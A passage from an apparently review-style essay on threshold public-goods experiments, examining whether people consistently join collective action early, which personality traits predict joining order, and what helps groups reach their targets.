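The spread of the mean ranks is better evidence. If the order were random, everyone's average would drift towards 4.5 over the rounds. After ten rounds, only about 1.5 per cent of players would average below 3, and another 1.5 per cent above 6. Among 186 people that is about three at each end, so a much larger number would show that some people tend to join earlier than others. Margetts and colleagues describe the distribution of means as apparently normal, but averages of random ranks also form a bell curve, so only the width of the curve can show whether people differ.

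The record of who started gives clearer evidence that first places went disproportionately to some people. Margetts and colleagues' analysis of which rounds met their target covers 217 rounds. Each round has one first contributor however many others follow, so the 186 players had about 217 first places to share, or 1.2 each. If these had fallen at random, about 30 per cent of players would never have gone first; just under half never did. This comparison works even if some players kept their tokens, but a player who rarely contributes has few chances to be first, so part of the concentration may reflect who contributes at all.

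### Unequal groups and missing contributors

The benchmark of 2.29 assumes groups of eight in which everyone contributes, and what chance would produce depends heavily on the number of contributors. Oxford groups had seven to ten members, who were free to give nothing. The most common median rank was 3, which suggests that many rounds had fewer than eight contributors, since random ranks from 1 to 8 would give medians clustered around 4.5.

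| Contributors in each round | Average rank | Standard deviation of ranks | Chance of averaging below 3 over ten rounds | Chance of averaging above 6 over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.71 | 16% | 0% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 2.29 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.87 | 0.2% | 28% |

With six contributors, random order alone produces a standard deviation in rank close to the early group's 1.67, and about one player in six looks early. With ten contributors, more than a quarter of players look late. A low mean rank could therefore come from playing in rounds where few people contributed, and a high one from playing in large groups. This would matter less if every player had played a similar mix of rounds. It would be safer to rescale the ranks so that the first contributor in each round scores 0 and the last scores 1.

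The average for the middle group also hides large differences between its members, whose standard deviations ranged from 0.488 to 3.827. A player gets 0.488 by taking one place in five rounds and a neighbouring place in the other two. If eight contributors joined in random order, the chance of a pattern like that over seven rounds would be about one in 7,000. At least one player in the middle group was therefore about as consistent as anybody could be, as we would expect of someone who always waits for about four others. A player with seven or more ranks between 1 and 8 could not reach 3.827, so the player with that value must have been in a larger group or contributed in only a few rounds.

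The Oxford data support the view that people differ in how early they tend to join. They give much weaker support to the claim that the earliest and latest joiners are consistent while those in the middle are not. The Munich results are also evidence against the order being pure chance, because some of the players' personality traits predicted their place in it.

### Does a threshold belong to the person or to the situation?

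A player who went first in every round of one game might not do so in a different game next month. Granovetter thought a person's threshold was specific to one riot and did not carry over to the next. One riot may engage a person's political beliefs, while another may strike the same person as too dangerous. Within a single riot, he expected thresholds to stay the same. On his account, members of a lynch mob arrive with their thresholds already formed, and only their behaviour changes during the lynching. He allowed for exceptions, such as the arrival of a large police force, which makes taking part riskier but may make it more attractive to people with certain political views.

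Margetts and colleagues set out to find people who would consistently join early, and expected personality to explain who they were, because personality is stable. Schüssler and colleagues describe a threshold as a person's "behavioral tendency to participate in a collective action", which sounds like a trait that persists from one project to the next.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people's thresholds can change from game to game while the order in which they join stays the same. Suppose Ann has a threshold of zero and Ben a threshold of two when the target is five, and their thresholds rise to two and four when the target is seven. Both thresholds change, as Granovetter would expect, but Ann joins before Ben each time. A stable order would be enough for the experimenters' purposes.

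Who joins early may depend on the cause. If Ann cares about the local park and Ben about the library, each may be early for one cause and late for the other. The Oxford players faced a different cause in each round, and those who rated the causes as more important overall tended to join earlier. But that result compares different players. Testing the effect of the situation would require checking whether the same player joined earlier in rounds whose causes mattered more to them. Each player in the Munich experiment faced only one target throughout, so we don't know whether the people who were early with a target of five would also have been early with a target of seven.

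Schüssler and colleagues draw on an idea from psychology that might explain when disposition affects behavior. In a "strong" situation, people have clear cues about what to do and personality has only a modest influence, whereas in a "weak" one the cues are ambiguous and personality matters more. By that reasoning, a Munich player who sees four contributions is in a fairly strong situation, since one more is certain to be profitable. A player who sees none has much less guidance. People might therefore differ more reliably in whether they make the first contribution than in whether they make the last one needed.

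### Do cooperative types last?

Neither the Oxford nor the Munich team invited its players back. The closest evidence comes from studies that classify people as conditional cooperators, free riders or something else, and then classify the same people again later. These types describe how much someone gives in response to others, not when they act, so they provide only indirect evidence about joining thresholds.

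In *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) had 72 people fill in the 21-row contribution table that Fischbacher and colleagues devised. They filled it in again two and a half months later, and 68 of them did so a third time after five months. The right-hand column shows how often people would have been assigned the same type by chance, given how common each type was.

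| Occasions compared | Same type | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 64% | 43% |
| Second and third | 69% | 42% |
| First and third | 59% | 42% |
| All three | 50% | 21% |

(Volk and colleagues give 21.3 per cent as the chance rate for two neighbouring occasions, but their own type shares show that this is the rate for all three.)

Types persist to some degree but are far from fixed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people's types was 0.37 from the first occasion to the second, 0.46 from the second to the third, and 0.29 across the full five months. Guessing that everyone would be a "conditional cooperator" on the third occasion would have been right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for guessing that each person would be the same type as last time.

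About three quarters of the conditional cooperators kept their type from one occasion to the next. Free riders were less stable at first, and more than half had changed type by the second occasion, mostly to conditional cooperation. Even so, the share of each type in the group hardly changed. If thresholds behave the same way, a population could keep the same distribution of thresholds, and so the same prospects for a cascade, while different people contributed early each time.

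Some of the switching is probably noise. Volk and colleagues found that 66.4 per cent of people stayed in the same category between occasions months apart. They compare this with a 2008 experiment by Muller and colleagues, who measured 60 people five times within one session and found that 66.7 per cent stayed in the same category from one game to the next. If preferences had been changing gradually, the longer gap should have produced more switching. It looks more as if many people have no firm answer and fill in the table a little differently each time.

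### Learning during the game

The people Volk and colleagues tested learned nothing about one another's decisions, which gave them little reason to change. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) studied what happens when people do get feedback. They had 134 people in Trento play ten rounds of a two-player game, with a new partner each round. The first player could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens to the second, who then had the same choice. The recipient of a transfer received three times the amount. Before every round, each person stated how they would respond to each possible first move.

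Only 26 per cent of players kept the same set of responses for all ten rounds. Andreozzi and colleagues called a player stable if their first-round strategy was also their most frequent one in the last five rounds. Of the players who began by giving nothing, whatever the other player did, 77 per cent were stable, compared with 30 per cent of those who began by exactly matching the first mover. Many of the matchers ended up giving nothing, but almost nobody switched from giving nothing to matching.

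Volk and colleagues found the reverse, since their conditional cooperators were the most stable group. An earlier study by Brosig and colleagues (2007) is more in line with Andreozzi and colleagues. According to Volk and colleagues, people in that study played a similar two-player game three times, a month apart, and the 43 per cent who made the same choice every time all chose selfishly. Feedback may explain part of the difference, and so may the way people were classified. Someone who goes from matching the other player exactly to giving slightly less has changed strategy in the Trento study, but would still count as a conditional cooperator for Volk and colleagues.

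The Trento result matters for joining order because Munich players also got feedback after every round. If a player switched from contributing first to waiting halfway through, their average rank over ten rounds would not describe their behaviour in either half.

### From one game to another

If early joining reflects a lasting disposition, people should behave similarly in related games. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for this in more than 7,000 people from four countries. In a representative Norwegian panel, contributions to a public good had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount people gave to a stranger and 0.13 with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Giving to a stranger was almost uncorrelated with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (0.05). A correlation of 0.22 means that one choice accounts for about 5 per cent of the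 variation in the other.

About four months later, Norwegians who had given nothing in the first two games cooperated at a rate of about 30 per cent, compared with roughly 50 per cent for those who had given something and 60 per cent for those who had given everything. Past behaviour therefore helped predict how groups would behave, though many individuals departed from it. Reigstad and colleagues also gave each person a stability score, equal to 1 minus the difference between their average choices on the two occasions (on a scale from 0 to 1). They rated 70.8 per cent of people as highly stable, with scores above 0.67, but two unrelated numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would also produce a score that high about 55 per cent of the time.

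Other comparisons between games are somewhat more encouraging. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games Predicts Behavior in Incentive-Matched Binary Dilemmas* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2019) matched the incentives in two kinds of task and found that people's average level of conditional cooperation in one significantly predicted their level in the other. *Conditional cooperation* (Eichenseer and Moser, 2020) found that a prisoner's dilemma was good at identifying conditional cooperators in a public-goods game, but less good at identifying selfish players. The similarity of the tasks seems to matter a great deal, and a real-time game with a provision point is not very similar to any of these.

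### Why more rounds on the same day would not settle it

Granovetter and the experimenters both predict that a player will behave consistently within a single session. This should happen if thresholds are a stable personal trait, but also if they depend on the situation, because the situation changes little in an hour. Finding that someone contributed early in nine rounds out of ten therefore favours neither view.

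Many temporary influences also last a whole session. A player may be short of money that week, or may have formed a low opinion of the other players after the first two rounds. Someone who happened to contribute first in round one and did well might keep doing so to avoid rethinking the decision. Ten more rounds would give a more precise average, but the same influences would still affect it.

A better test would bring the same people back several weeks later, put them in groups with strangers, and change the target or the stakes for some of them. If the people who joined early in the first session also joined early in the second, whether or not the game had changed, that would point to a lasting disposition. If this was true only of people who played the same game twice, it would suggest that thresholds depend on the situation, as they do in Granovetter's model.

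Such a study would need many rounds in each session, because a person's rank in a single round is noisy. Suppose that people's true average ranks have a standard deviation of one place, and that each person's rank varies from round to round with a standard deviation of two. Even if everyone's disposition were perfectly stable, the correlation between people's ranks in one round of the first session and one round of the next would be only 0.2. If ranks were averaged over ten rounds in each session, the correlation would be about 0.7. The low correlations that Reigstad and colleagues found may understate how stable people are for the same reason, because most of them compare a single decision with one other.

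## How do early joiners differ from late joiners?

If some people tend to join earlier than others, a personality questionnaire might help identify them in advance. In Oxford, Margetts and colleagues used a very short questionnaire to measure the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard set in psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They also measured locus of control, the extent to which people believe they control what happens to them. In Munich, Schüssler and colleagues used the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, which measures six traits, including honesty.

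The Munich team measured social value orientation with 15 choices in which each player divided money between themselves and someone else. The choices together give an angle, which is zero for a person who ignores the other's payoff and larger for someone who gives it more weight. The players' angles ranged from −16 to 46 degrees, with an average of 17 and a standard deviation of 13.

In the table, a negative number means that people with more of the trait joined earlier.

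| Trait | Oxford: change in average joining rank from the lowest to the highest possible score | Munich: shift in joining order per point on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −1.79 (0.61)* | −0.22 (0.11)* |
| Agreeableness | +3.06 (0.71)* | −0.10 (0.12) |
| Conscientiousness | −0.15 (0.79) | +0.26 (0.10)* |
| Openness | +0.39 (0.88) | +0.06 (0.12) |
| Emotional stability | −0.17 (0.63) | +0.07 (0.10), for emotionality, roughly its opposite |
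| Honesty | not measured | −0.12 (0.11) |
| Sense of control over one's life | −2.23 (0.92)* | not measured |
| Prosocial orientation | no significant effect | −0.020 per degree (0.005)* |
| People | 180 (177 for sense of control) | 214, who made 1,510 contributions |

(Standard errors are in brackets, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.)

Extraverts joined earlier in both experiments. Every other clear result comes from only one of the two. Margetts and colleagues write that extraverts had a "higher" rank, but the coefficients for extraversion are negative, meaning that extraverts had lower rank numbers and joined earlier.

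Margetts and colleagues do not state the scale of their trait scores, but the coefficients make sense only if scores run from 0 to 1. On a seven-point scale, the most agreeable people would join 18 places after the least agreeable, which is impossible in groups of at most ten. Few people score at either extreme, so a comparison across half the scale is more realistic. Two people that far apart on a trait would join about 0.9 places apart for extraversion, 1.1 for sense of control and 1.5 for agreeableness.

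The Munich numbers are shifts on the hidden scale of an ordered probit, where the random variation from round to round has a standard deviation of one. If a player who is among the first three contributors in half of the rounds they contribute to were one standard deviation more prosocial, that share would rise to about 60 per cent. The same increase in extraversion instead would raise it from half to 56 per cent, and in conscientiousness would lower it to 44 per cent.

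### Why the two experiments disagree

The conflicting results on agreeableness are the hardest to explain. In the Big Five, agreeableness covers both cooperating unprompted and responding cooperatively to what others do. The HEXACO counts the first as honesty and only the second, which includes patience and forgiving people who have exploited you, as agreeableness. Schüssler and colleagues therefore expected honest people to join early and agreeable people to join late. They found that agreeableness had no clear effect and that honest people joined earlier only when the target was five. If agreeableness in Oxford was a blend of the two Munich traits, we would expect agreeable people there to have joined slightly early. They joined late, so the difference in definitions makes the results harder to reconcile.

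The two regressions also adjust for different variables. The Munich regression includes trust and willingness to retaliate, while the Oxford regression adjusts only for the other four traits and for how important players found the causes. Agreeable people in Munich were more trusting (a correlation of 0.41) and less inclined to retaliate (−0.42), so adjusting for trust and retaliation may have absorbed some of the effect of agreeableness. But this explains the conflicting results only if trusting or forgiving people join late, which would be odd, since a trusting person has more reason to expect others to follow.

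The disagreement about social value orientation is easier to understand. An Oxford player could go first by giving a single token, so generous people could show it in how much they gave instead of when. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, Margetts and colleagues found that social value orientation was the most consistent predictor of how much people gave. Munich players could not vary the amount, so they could show generosity only in whether and when they contributed. The studies also measured social value orientation differently. The Oxford analysis sorted people into "pro-self" and "pro-social" categories, which loses the differences within each category.

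The findings on conscientiousness may not really conflict. The Oxford estimate is so imprecise that the most conscientious people could plausibly have joined anywhere from 1.7 places earlier to 1.4 places later than the least conscientious.

Some of the results may also be flukes. Each team tested seven characteristics, and if none of them mattered, each team would still have about a 30 per cent chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level. A common correction divides 5 per cent by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below about 0.007. Agreeableness and extraversion pass in Oxford, as does social value orientation in Munich. Conscientiousness in Munich narrowly fails (p ≈ 0.009). Sense of control in Oxford (p ≈ 0.02 for the average rank) and extraversion in Munich (p ≈ 0.05) also fail. Still, extraversion is the only trait with supporting evidence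 from two separate groups of people.

In Munich, extraversion and conscientiousness had clear effects only when the target was five. With a target of seven, the estimate for extraversion was close to zero (−0.04), but it came from only 72 people, and its difference from the estimate for a target of five could easily be due to chance.

### Whether people contribute, and when

A trait can affect whether someone contributes without affecting when, or the reverse. Schüssler and colleagues analysed the two questions separately. Across all 3,600 decisions, including those by players without live information, prosocial orientation was the only one of the seven characteristics that predicted whether a player contributed. A player one standard deviation more prosocial was about 7 percentage points more likely to contribute. Extraversion and conscientiousness, which predicted the order in which players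 contributed, had no significant effect on whether they contributed.

The exception was the version with a target of seven and live information, where prosocial players were no more likely to contribute than anyone else. Players contributed in 80 per cent of decisions in this version, compared with 65 per cent when the target was five, perhaps because selfish players had little hope of free-riding. Prosocial players still tended to join earlier than selfish players, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.1).

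The analysis of joining order probably understates the effect of prosocial orientation, because it leaves out rounds in which a player kept the tokens, and less prosocial players keep them more often.

### The first contribution and the pivotal one

Schüssler and colleagues also examined who made the first contribution in a group and who made the pivotal one. Judging by the number of groups and their success rates, about 18 per cent of the contributions by players with live information were the first in their group, and about 15 per cent were pivotal.

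| | Chance that a contribution is the first | Chance that it is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more prosocial | +4.4 points | −5.2 points |
| One standard deviation more conscientious | −3.8 points | +3.5 points |

Players who care only about tokens and assume no one will contribute after them should contribute only when their contribution would meet the threshold. The results lean in that direction. Less prosocial people made a larger share of their contributions when one more was certain to meet the threshold, while more prosocial people more often contributed when no one else had yet.

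However, the findings in the two columns partly overlap, since a player who goes first cannot also be pivotal. A stricter test leaves out every contribution that made success certain. Among the 1,193 contributions made while the outcome was still in doubt, prosocial people again joined earlier (p < 0.01), so the effect isn't only due to selfish players waiting to be pivotal. The effects of extraversion and conscientiousness had the same direction in this smaller set, but the evidence for them was weaker (p < 0.1).

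People who scored higher on emotionality, a HEXACO trait that includes anxiety and sensitivity, were somewhat less likely to contribute first (p < 0.1). Schüssler and colleagues call this an effect of emotional *stability*, which would reverse its meaning, but the variable in their regression is emotionality. It would make sense for anxious people to be reluctant to risk 100 tokens on strangers. Extraverts joined earlier overall but were not significantly more likely than others to make the first contribution.

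### Who volunteers to lead when there is no target

Economists have studied a similar choice in public-goods games without a provision point, where a "leader" contributes first and the others see the amount. Leading usually costs money, as any contribution does when there is no target to reach.

Arbak and Villeval (2011), in *Voluntary leadership*, had 141 students in Lyon play 30 rounds in groups of three. In most rounds, players could volunteer to contribute first, and the computer picked one of the volunteers at random. About a quarter of players volunteered in a typical round, though leaders earned about 20 to 25 per cent less than followers. Men were about 10 percentage points more likely to volunteer than women, but women who had given generously to charity at the start of the session were the most willing to lead.

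Personality mattered little. People who scored as more agreeable on a 60-item Big Five questionnaire were slightly less likely to volunteer (p < 0.1), in line with the Oxford results. Extraversion had no significant effect, possibly because volunteers in Lyon did not have to be quick. In Oxford or Munich, a fast player could get in ahead of someone equally willing, and extraverts may act sooner once they have decided to contribute. The games differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

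The volunteers whom the computer did not pick could change their contribution before following the leader. Arbak and Villeval used these changes to learn why people had volunteered. Someone who wants to help the group should give about the same in either role, while someone who hopes to influence the others, or to look good, has less reason to give as a follower. Women mostly kept their original amount, and men cut theirs by about 2.7 units more than women did, out of an endowment of 20. Arbak and Villeval conclude that some people volunteer to lead in order to encourage contributions they will profit from, some out of altruism, and some to protect their image.

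In *Who are the Voluntary Leaders?*, Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger (2012) asked whether leaders differ in how they respond to other people's contributions. Forty people in Montpellier first filled in the contribution table that Fischbacher and colleagues devised, then played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, anyone could become the leader by contributing within the first 60 seconds, and the others then chose simultaneously.

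Somebody led in 191 of the 200 rounds, usually within ten seconds. Conditional cooperators led in 32 per cent of their rounds and free riders in 16 per cent. If all players had led equally often, each would have led in about 24 per cent. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant after adjusting for sex, education and family background, but the comparison is based on 15 conditional cooperators and nine free riders.

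Préget and colleagues' results favour the idea that conditional cooperators lead because they assume others are like themselves and so expect a good example to work. The researchers had also considered that these people might wait, since they say in the contribution table that they would give little when others give little. Someone classed as a "conditional cooperator" from the table may therefore be an early joiner, with a joining threshold of zero. Eight of the nine free riders also led at least once, though none did so in the first round.

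### Expectations, risk and speed

Expectations may explain more than personality does. *Who Makes a Good Leader?*, a 2009 study by Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, examined how people's cooperativeness and beliefs about others affect how they lead. According to Préget and colleagues, each player made choices both as a leader and as a follower, and predicted what the follower would give. Groups did best under cooperative leaders, partly because cooperative people were more optimistic about their followers. Nobody volunteered to lead, so the experiment shows how optimism affects leaders' contributions but not who chooses to lead.

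In some rounds of Arbak and Villeval's experiment, players could see whether each of the others had given more or less than the average to charity. A player grouped with two below-average donors was about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer to lead. Past experience had a larger effect. A leader was about 15 points more likely to volunteer again in the next round when the followers' combined contributions were higher by an amount equal to the leader's own. Leaders seem to stop volunteering when others do not follow them.

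The two threshold experiments provide less evidence on this question. Margetts and colleagues cite work by Boone and others, who found that people with a strong sense of control tend to try to influence the other players in social dilemmas. Such people joined early in Oxford, possibly because they believed others would follow, but the analysis does not include players' expectations.

In theory, a cautious player should have a higher threshold than a neutral one with the same beliefs. Schüssler and colleagues measured caution by asking players to choose between safer and riskier gambles, but they used it only as a control and didn't report an estimate of its effect on joining order. Caution probably doesn't explain the other Munich results, because its correlations with prosocial orientation (−0.01), extraversion (−0.04) and conscientiousness (−0.01) were close to zero.

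Decision speed is a more serious rival explanation for the effect of prosocial orientation. Mischkowski and Glöckner (2016), in *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, studied 743 people who each played a public-goods game once, without a target and without seeing what others did. Prosocial people who decided faster gave more, but speed was unrelated to how much selfish people gave. If generous contributors also tend to decide quickly, they would be among the first to join in Munich even if they ignored the count.

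The Munich groups without live information could help show whether prosocial players contribute early because they are faster or because they have lower thresholds. If they also contributed sooner than selfish players when they couldn't see the count, speed would be at least part of the explanation. If they were early only when they could see it, lower thresholds would be the more likely explanation. Schüssler and colleagues compared average contribution times with and without live information, but did not compare prosocial and selfish players within each version.

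Joining late may not mean that conscientious people have high thresholds, either. Schüssler and colleagues expected them to join late because they think before acting, and that alone could delay them.

### How much do traits explain?

The coefficients and standard errors imply that, in Oxford, agreeableness accounts for roughly 10 per cent of the variation in players' average ranks that the other variables leave unexplained. Extraversion accounts for about 5 per cent, and sense of control, in a separate regression, for about 3 per cent. The shares for extraversion and sense of control overlap, because extraverts also tended to feel more in control of their lives (a correlation of 0.34) and Margetts and colleagues never put the two traits in the same regression.

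In Munich, prosocial orientation, extraversion and conscientiousness together explain at most about 10 per cent of the variation in joining order, and prosocial orientation accounts for more than half of that. This figure is for single rounds, which are noisy, whereas the Oxford figures are for averages over 7 to 14 rounds. The Munich traits could therefore explain a larger share of the lasting differences between people.

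A questionnaire that accounted for 10 per cent of the variation would not be much use for predicting who will join early. If we used it to split people into earlier and later halves, we would place about 60 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin. It would probably do worse on new people, because both teams estimated the effects from the players they were describing.

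First-round behavior may predict later leadership better than a person's type does. In Montpellier, people who led in the first round were about 34 percentage points more likely to lead in a later round than people who had not, after adjustment for type and background. The corresponding gap between conditional cooperators and free riders was 24 points.

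## What gets a group to its target when many members wait?

In Granovetter's model, nobody joins if nobody starts, however willing the others are to follow. Margetts and colleagues therefore expected groups with more early joiners to reach their targets more often. They tested this on 217 Oxford rounds by comparing those that reached the target with those that did not.

### Starters and holdouts in Oxford

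Rounds were more likely to succeed when the group cared about the cause, when the first contribution was large, and when the members were extraverted. Among the personality measures, the least extraverted member's score predicted success most clearly (p ≈ 0.001). The group's average score was a weaker predictor (p ≈ 0.05), and the most extraverted member's score was not a significant predictor.

The groups that did well were the ones without a very reserved member, whereas one very outgoing member should have been enough if groups just needed a starter. Margetts and colleagues take this to mean that the successful groups contained fewer people with high thresholds. That is plausible under the rules, because a group of eight needed 48 tokens and nobody could give more than 10, so even the keenest starter needed at least four others to join.

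The associations are large. Suppose a group has an even chance of success. If trait scores run from 0 to 1 and the first contribution enters the regression as a share of the 10 tokens, a first contribution three tokens larger goes with a chance of roughly 75 to 85 per cent. So does a least extraverted member who scores a fifth of the scale higher. (The range is there because the paper does not say which of two common regression models it used.)

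The results for other traits fit the theory less well. In Oxford, people with a strong sense of control over their lives tended to join early and agreeable people tended to join late, but neither trait predicted whether a group succeeded. If groups reached their targets because some members joined early, both traits should have had some effect on success, although 217 rounds may be too few to detect a weak one.

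The result for the least extraverted member also depends on fewer people than it seems to. Each player took part in about nine of these rounds, and a very reserved player would be the least extraverted member of the group in nearly all of them. A few such players who rarely gave anything could produce much of the pattern.

The link between the first contribution and success is a correlation, and it could arise even if no one follows the first contributor's example. The first contribution counts towards the target, so a group that starts with 10 tokens needs 38 more, while a group that starts with one needs 47. Someone who expects the others to be generous, perhaps because the last round went well, may also give more at the start, and the others may share that optimism. The analysis adjusts for how important the group found the cause, but not for optimism.

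Randomly reshuffling the groups every round solves part of this problem, because extraverts did not choose to play with people who were likely to succeed. But nobody can assign extraversion at random, and extraverts differ from other people in more than how soon they join. To measure how a first contributor affects the rest of the group, an experimenter would have to choose that person at random, and ideally the size of the first contribution too, then compare what the others do.

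### Unequal members

Every player in Oxford and Munich began with the same number of tokens. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) also examines unequal amounts. In one part of the study, 554 people played a threshold game in pairs for 20 rounds. Each pair had 48 tokens every round, split either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12, and could always reach the target if both players gave half their tokens.

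Pairs with unequal endowments reached the target less often, especially in the early rounds. Making one player's contributions more productive than the other's, while keeping endowments equal, did not have this effect.

Wang and colleagues suggest that unequal players disagree about what is fair. Suppose both players are equally productive, so the pair needs 24 tokens. The richer player may think each should give 12, which would take everything the poorer one has. The poorer player may think each should give half of what they have, which is 18 from the richer player and 6 from the poorer. If each acts on their own idea of fairness, the richer player gives 12 and the poorer gives 6, so they miss the target by six tokens even though neither was waiting for the other to start.

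### What followers do after a first move

*Leader-Selection Mechanisms and Matching Protocols in Public Goods Games* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to assigning starters at random. In the study, 256 students at Tsinghua University played ten rounds online in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the common pot paid each member 0.4 tokens. The game had no target. The study compared four rules.

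| Rule | What happens | Average contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | All four choose at once | 7.1 |
| Random leader | The computer picks one member to go first | 7.8 |
| Voluntary leader | The computer picks a candidate; if the candidate refuses, all four choose at once | 7.7 |
| Delegated leadership | The computer picks a candidate; if the candidate refuses, the other three go first | 5.6 |

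Later movers gave about 0.53 tokens more for each extra token the first mover gave, or for each extra token in the first movers' average when three people went first. But the four rules did not differ significantly in how much people contributed overall.

The two findings are compatible. Followers responded to the amount the leader gave, and leaders picked by lot gave only about half of their tokens, so they often set a modest example. The 0.53 figure may also overstate the leader's influence, since the experimenters assigned who led but not how much the leader gave. In groups that stayed together, one good round could make both the leader and the followers give more in the next.

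Even if the whole 0.53 were due to the leader's influence, the leader would barely profit from leading. With three followers, an extra token from the leader would bring in about 1.6 more, and the leader's share of those 2.6 tokens would be 1.03. The leader would therefore gain 3 per cent compared with safely keeping the token.

Comparing groups that have a willing leader with groups that don't can be misleading, as the results under the voluntary rule show. Among groups that stayed together, members gave an average of 12.0 tokens when the candidate agreed to lead and 2.4 when the candidate refused. But across both outcomes, members of these groups gave an average of 8.05 tokens, almost the same as the 8.04 in groups that never had a leader. The offer of leadership apparently sorted rounds into cooperative and uncooperative ones without making people more cooperative overall. Chen and colleagues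 warn against reading the gap between 12.0 and 2.4 as an effect of leadership.

Candidates were also less willing to lead when refusing would pass the job to others. About 27 per cent accepted under this delegated rule, compared with about 57 per cent under the voluntary one. When three people had to go first because someone else had declined, they gave little, and the person who had declined gave even less.

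A target could make first moves either more or less effective than this. In Erev and Rapoport's groups of five, moving in sequence clearly helped, because later players could tell when the group needed them. But Wang and colleagues point out that when one player gives more, a partner may give less because the pair now needs less to reach the threshold. A generous first contribution brings a group closer to its target, but it may also lead some of the other members not to contribute.

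### Good starts in Honduran villages

Early contributions may have their effect over many rounds instead of within one. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, followed 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras, who played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Each round, players had 12 lempiras, about a quarter of a typical day's cash income, and chose simultaneously how much to put into a pot that the experimenters doubled and split equally. This game again had no target.

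Most people finished on the same side of the average first contribution as they began. Of those who began above it, 69 per cent were above it in round ten, compared with only about 18 per cent of those who began below it. Villages where many people gave a lot at first also tended to finish with high contributions. The estimated chance of a high finish passed one half when about 60 per cent of players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round.

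There are reasons to doubt that this 60 per cent marks a cascade like Granovetter's, although Papamichalis and colleagues describe it as a critical mass. Each village had several groups of five that couldn't see each other, so high contributors in one group could not have drawn in players in another. If generous people stay generous, a village that starts with many of them will finish with many of them, even if nobody influences anyone else.

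The 5.75 lempiras figure is not a tipping point in Schelling's sense either, though the paper calls it one. Participation climbs above a tipping point and falls below it. In Honduras, people who gave more than 5.75 lempiras tended to give less the next time, and people who gave less than that tended to give more. Contributions may have been drifting towards that level, but we would see the same pattern if people's choices varied a little from round to round.

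The evidence that players copied their groups is mixed. In one analysis, which tries to isolate the influence of the other members, a player's giving rose almost one for one with what the others had given in the previous round. In another, the others' previous contributions had no clear effect. The researchers trust the first analysis more. The other members probably had some influence, since many people in other experiments are conditional cooperators, but the village results don't show how much.

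A group can recover from low initial contributions if it has some way to correct them. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) found that initial contributions strongly predicted a group's overall success only when its members could not punish one another.

### Seeing the count

The Munich experiment gives firmer evidence about rules than about people, because Schüssler and colleagues assigned the rules at random. The table shows how often groups reached their target.

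| | Live information | No information |
|---|---|---|
| Target of five | 88% | 84% |
| Target of seven | 77% | 27% |

Hiding the count lowered groups' success rate by four percentage points when they needed five contributors, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45), and by 50 points when they needed seven.

Schüssler and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect. Five willing people out of eight are easy to find, so there was little left for information to improve. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that players who can't see each other each contribute with a probability of 72 per cent, independently of the rest. A group of eight then gets at least five contributors 84 per cent of the time and at least seven only 30 per cent of the time. Those numbers are very close to the right-hand column, so we don't need to suppose that people without information became much less willing when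 the target rose. About the same willingness goes a long way towards five and not very far towards seven. (Players without live information actually contributed in 67 per cent of their decisions, slightly less than the calculation assumes.)

Players with live information and a target of seven contributed in 80 per cent of their decisions. If they had done so independently, their groups would have succeeded about 49 per cent of the time, but they actually succeeded 77 per cent of the time. Live information therefore seems to have helped both by getting people to contribute more often and by concentrating their contributions in the same rounds, instead of leaving them scattered across rounds that failed anyway.

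The screen could do this by showing hesitant players when their tokens are needed. A target of five lets three players keep their tokens, and the group can reach it without anyone knowing which three, but a target of seven lets only one player do so. A hesitant player who can't see the count may hope to be that one, and if two players hold out in that hope, the group fails. With the count on the screen, both see it stop at six as second 60 approaches, and each knows that contributing 100 tokens will now return 437.5.

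Failure also seems to have led to more failure when players couldn't see the count of contributors. In the first round, every group reached its target, even those that needed seven contributors and had no information. Over the next nine rounds, groups with that target and no information succeeded less than a fifth of the time. A player who has lost 100 tokens in a group that fell short has good reason to keep their tokens next time, and with a target of seven, one more player holding back can be enough to make the next group fail.

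The statistical tests treat every group in every round as a separate case, although the same 24 people met repeatedly within a session. Only three sessions had the target of seven without information. The drop to 27 per cent is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but the difference between 88 and 77 per cent is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests.

Players can also benefit from seeing whether others have sought information about the target. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) had pairs of players contribute towards a target that was equally likely to be low or high. Without further information, pairs reached it 27 per cent of the time. Success rose to 39 per cent when each player could privately buy a hint about the target that was 90 per cent accurate, and to 50 per cent when players could also see whether their partner had bought a hint, though not what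 it said. Buyers gave more when they saw that their partner had also bought one, and less when they saw that the partner had not. Players seem to have taken buying a hint as a sign that their partner was ready to contribute.

### Uncertain deadlines and early rewards

A group in which everyone waits may run out of time. One remedy is to make the deadline uncertain, which makes waiting riskier. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, using a collective-risk game with 246 people in Brussels, in groups of six. Each player had 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 per round. The group's target was 120 units, so a fair share was 20 each. A group that missed the target faced a 90 per cent chance of losing everything its members had kept.

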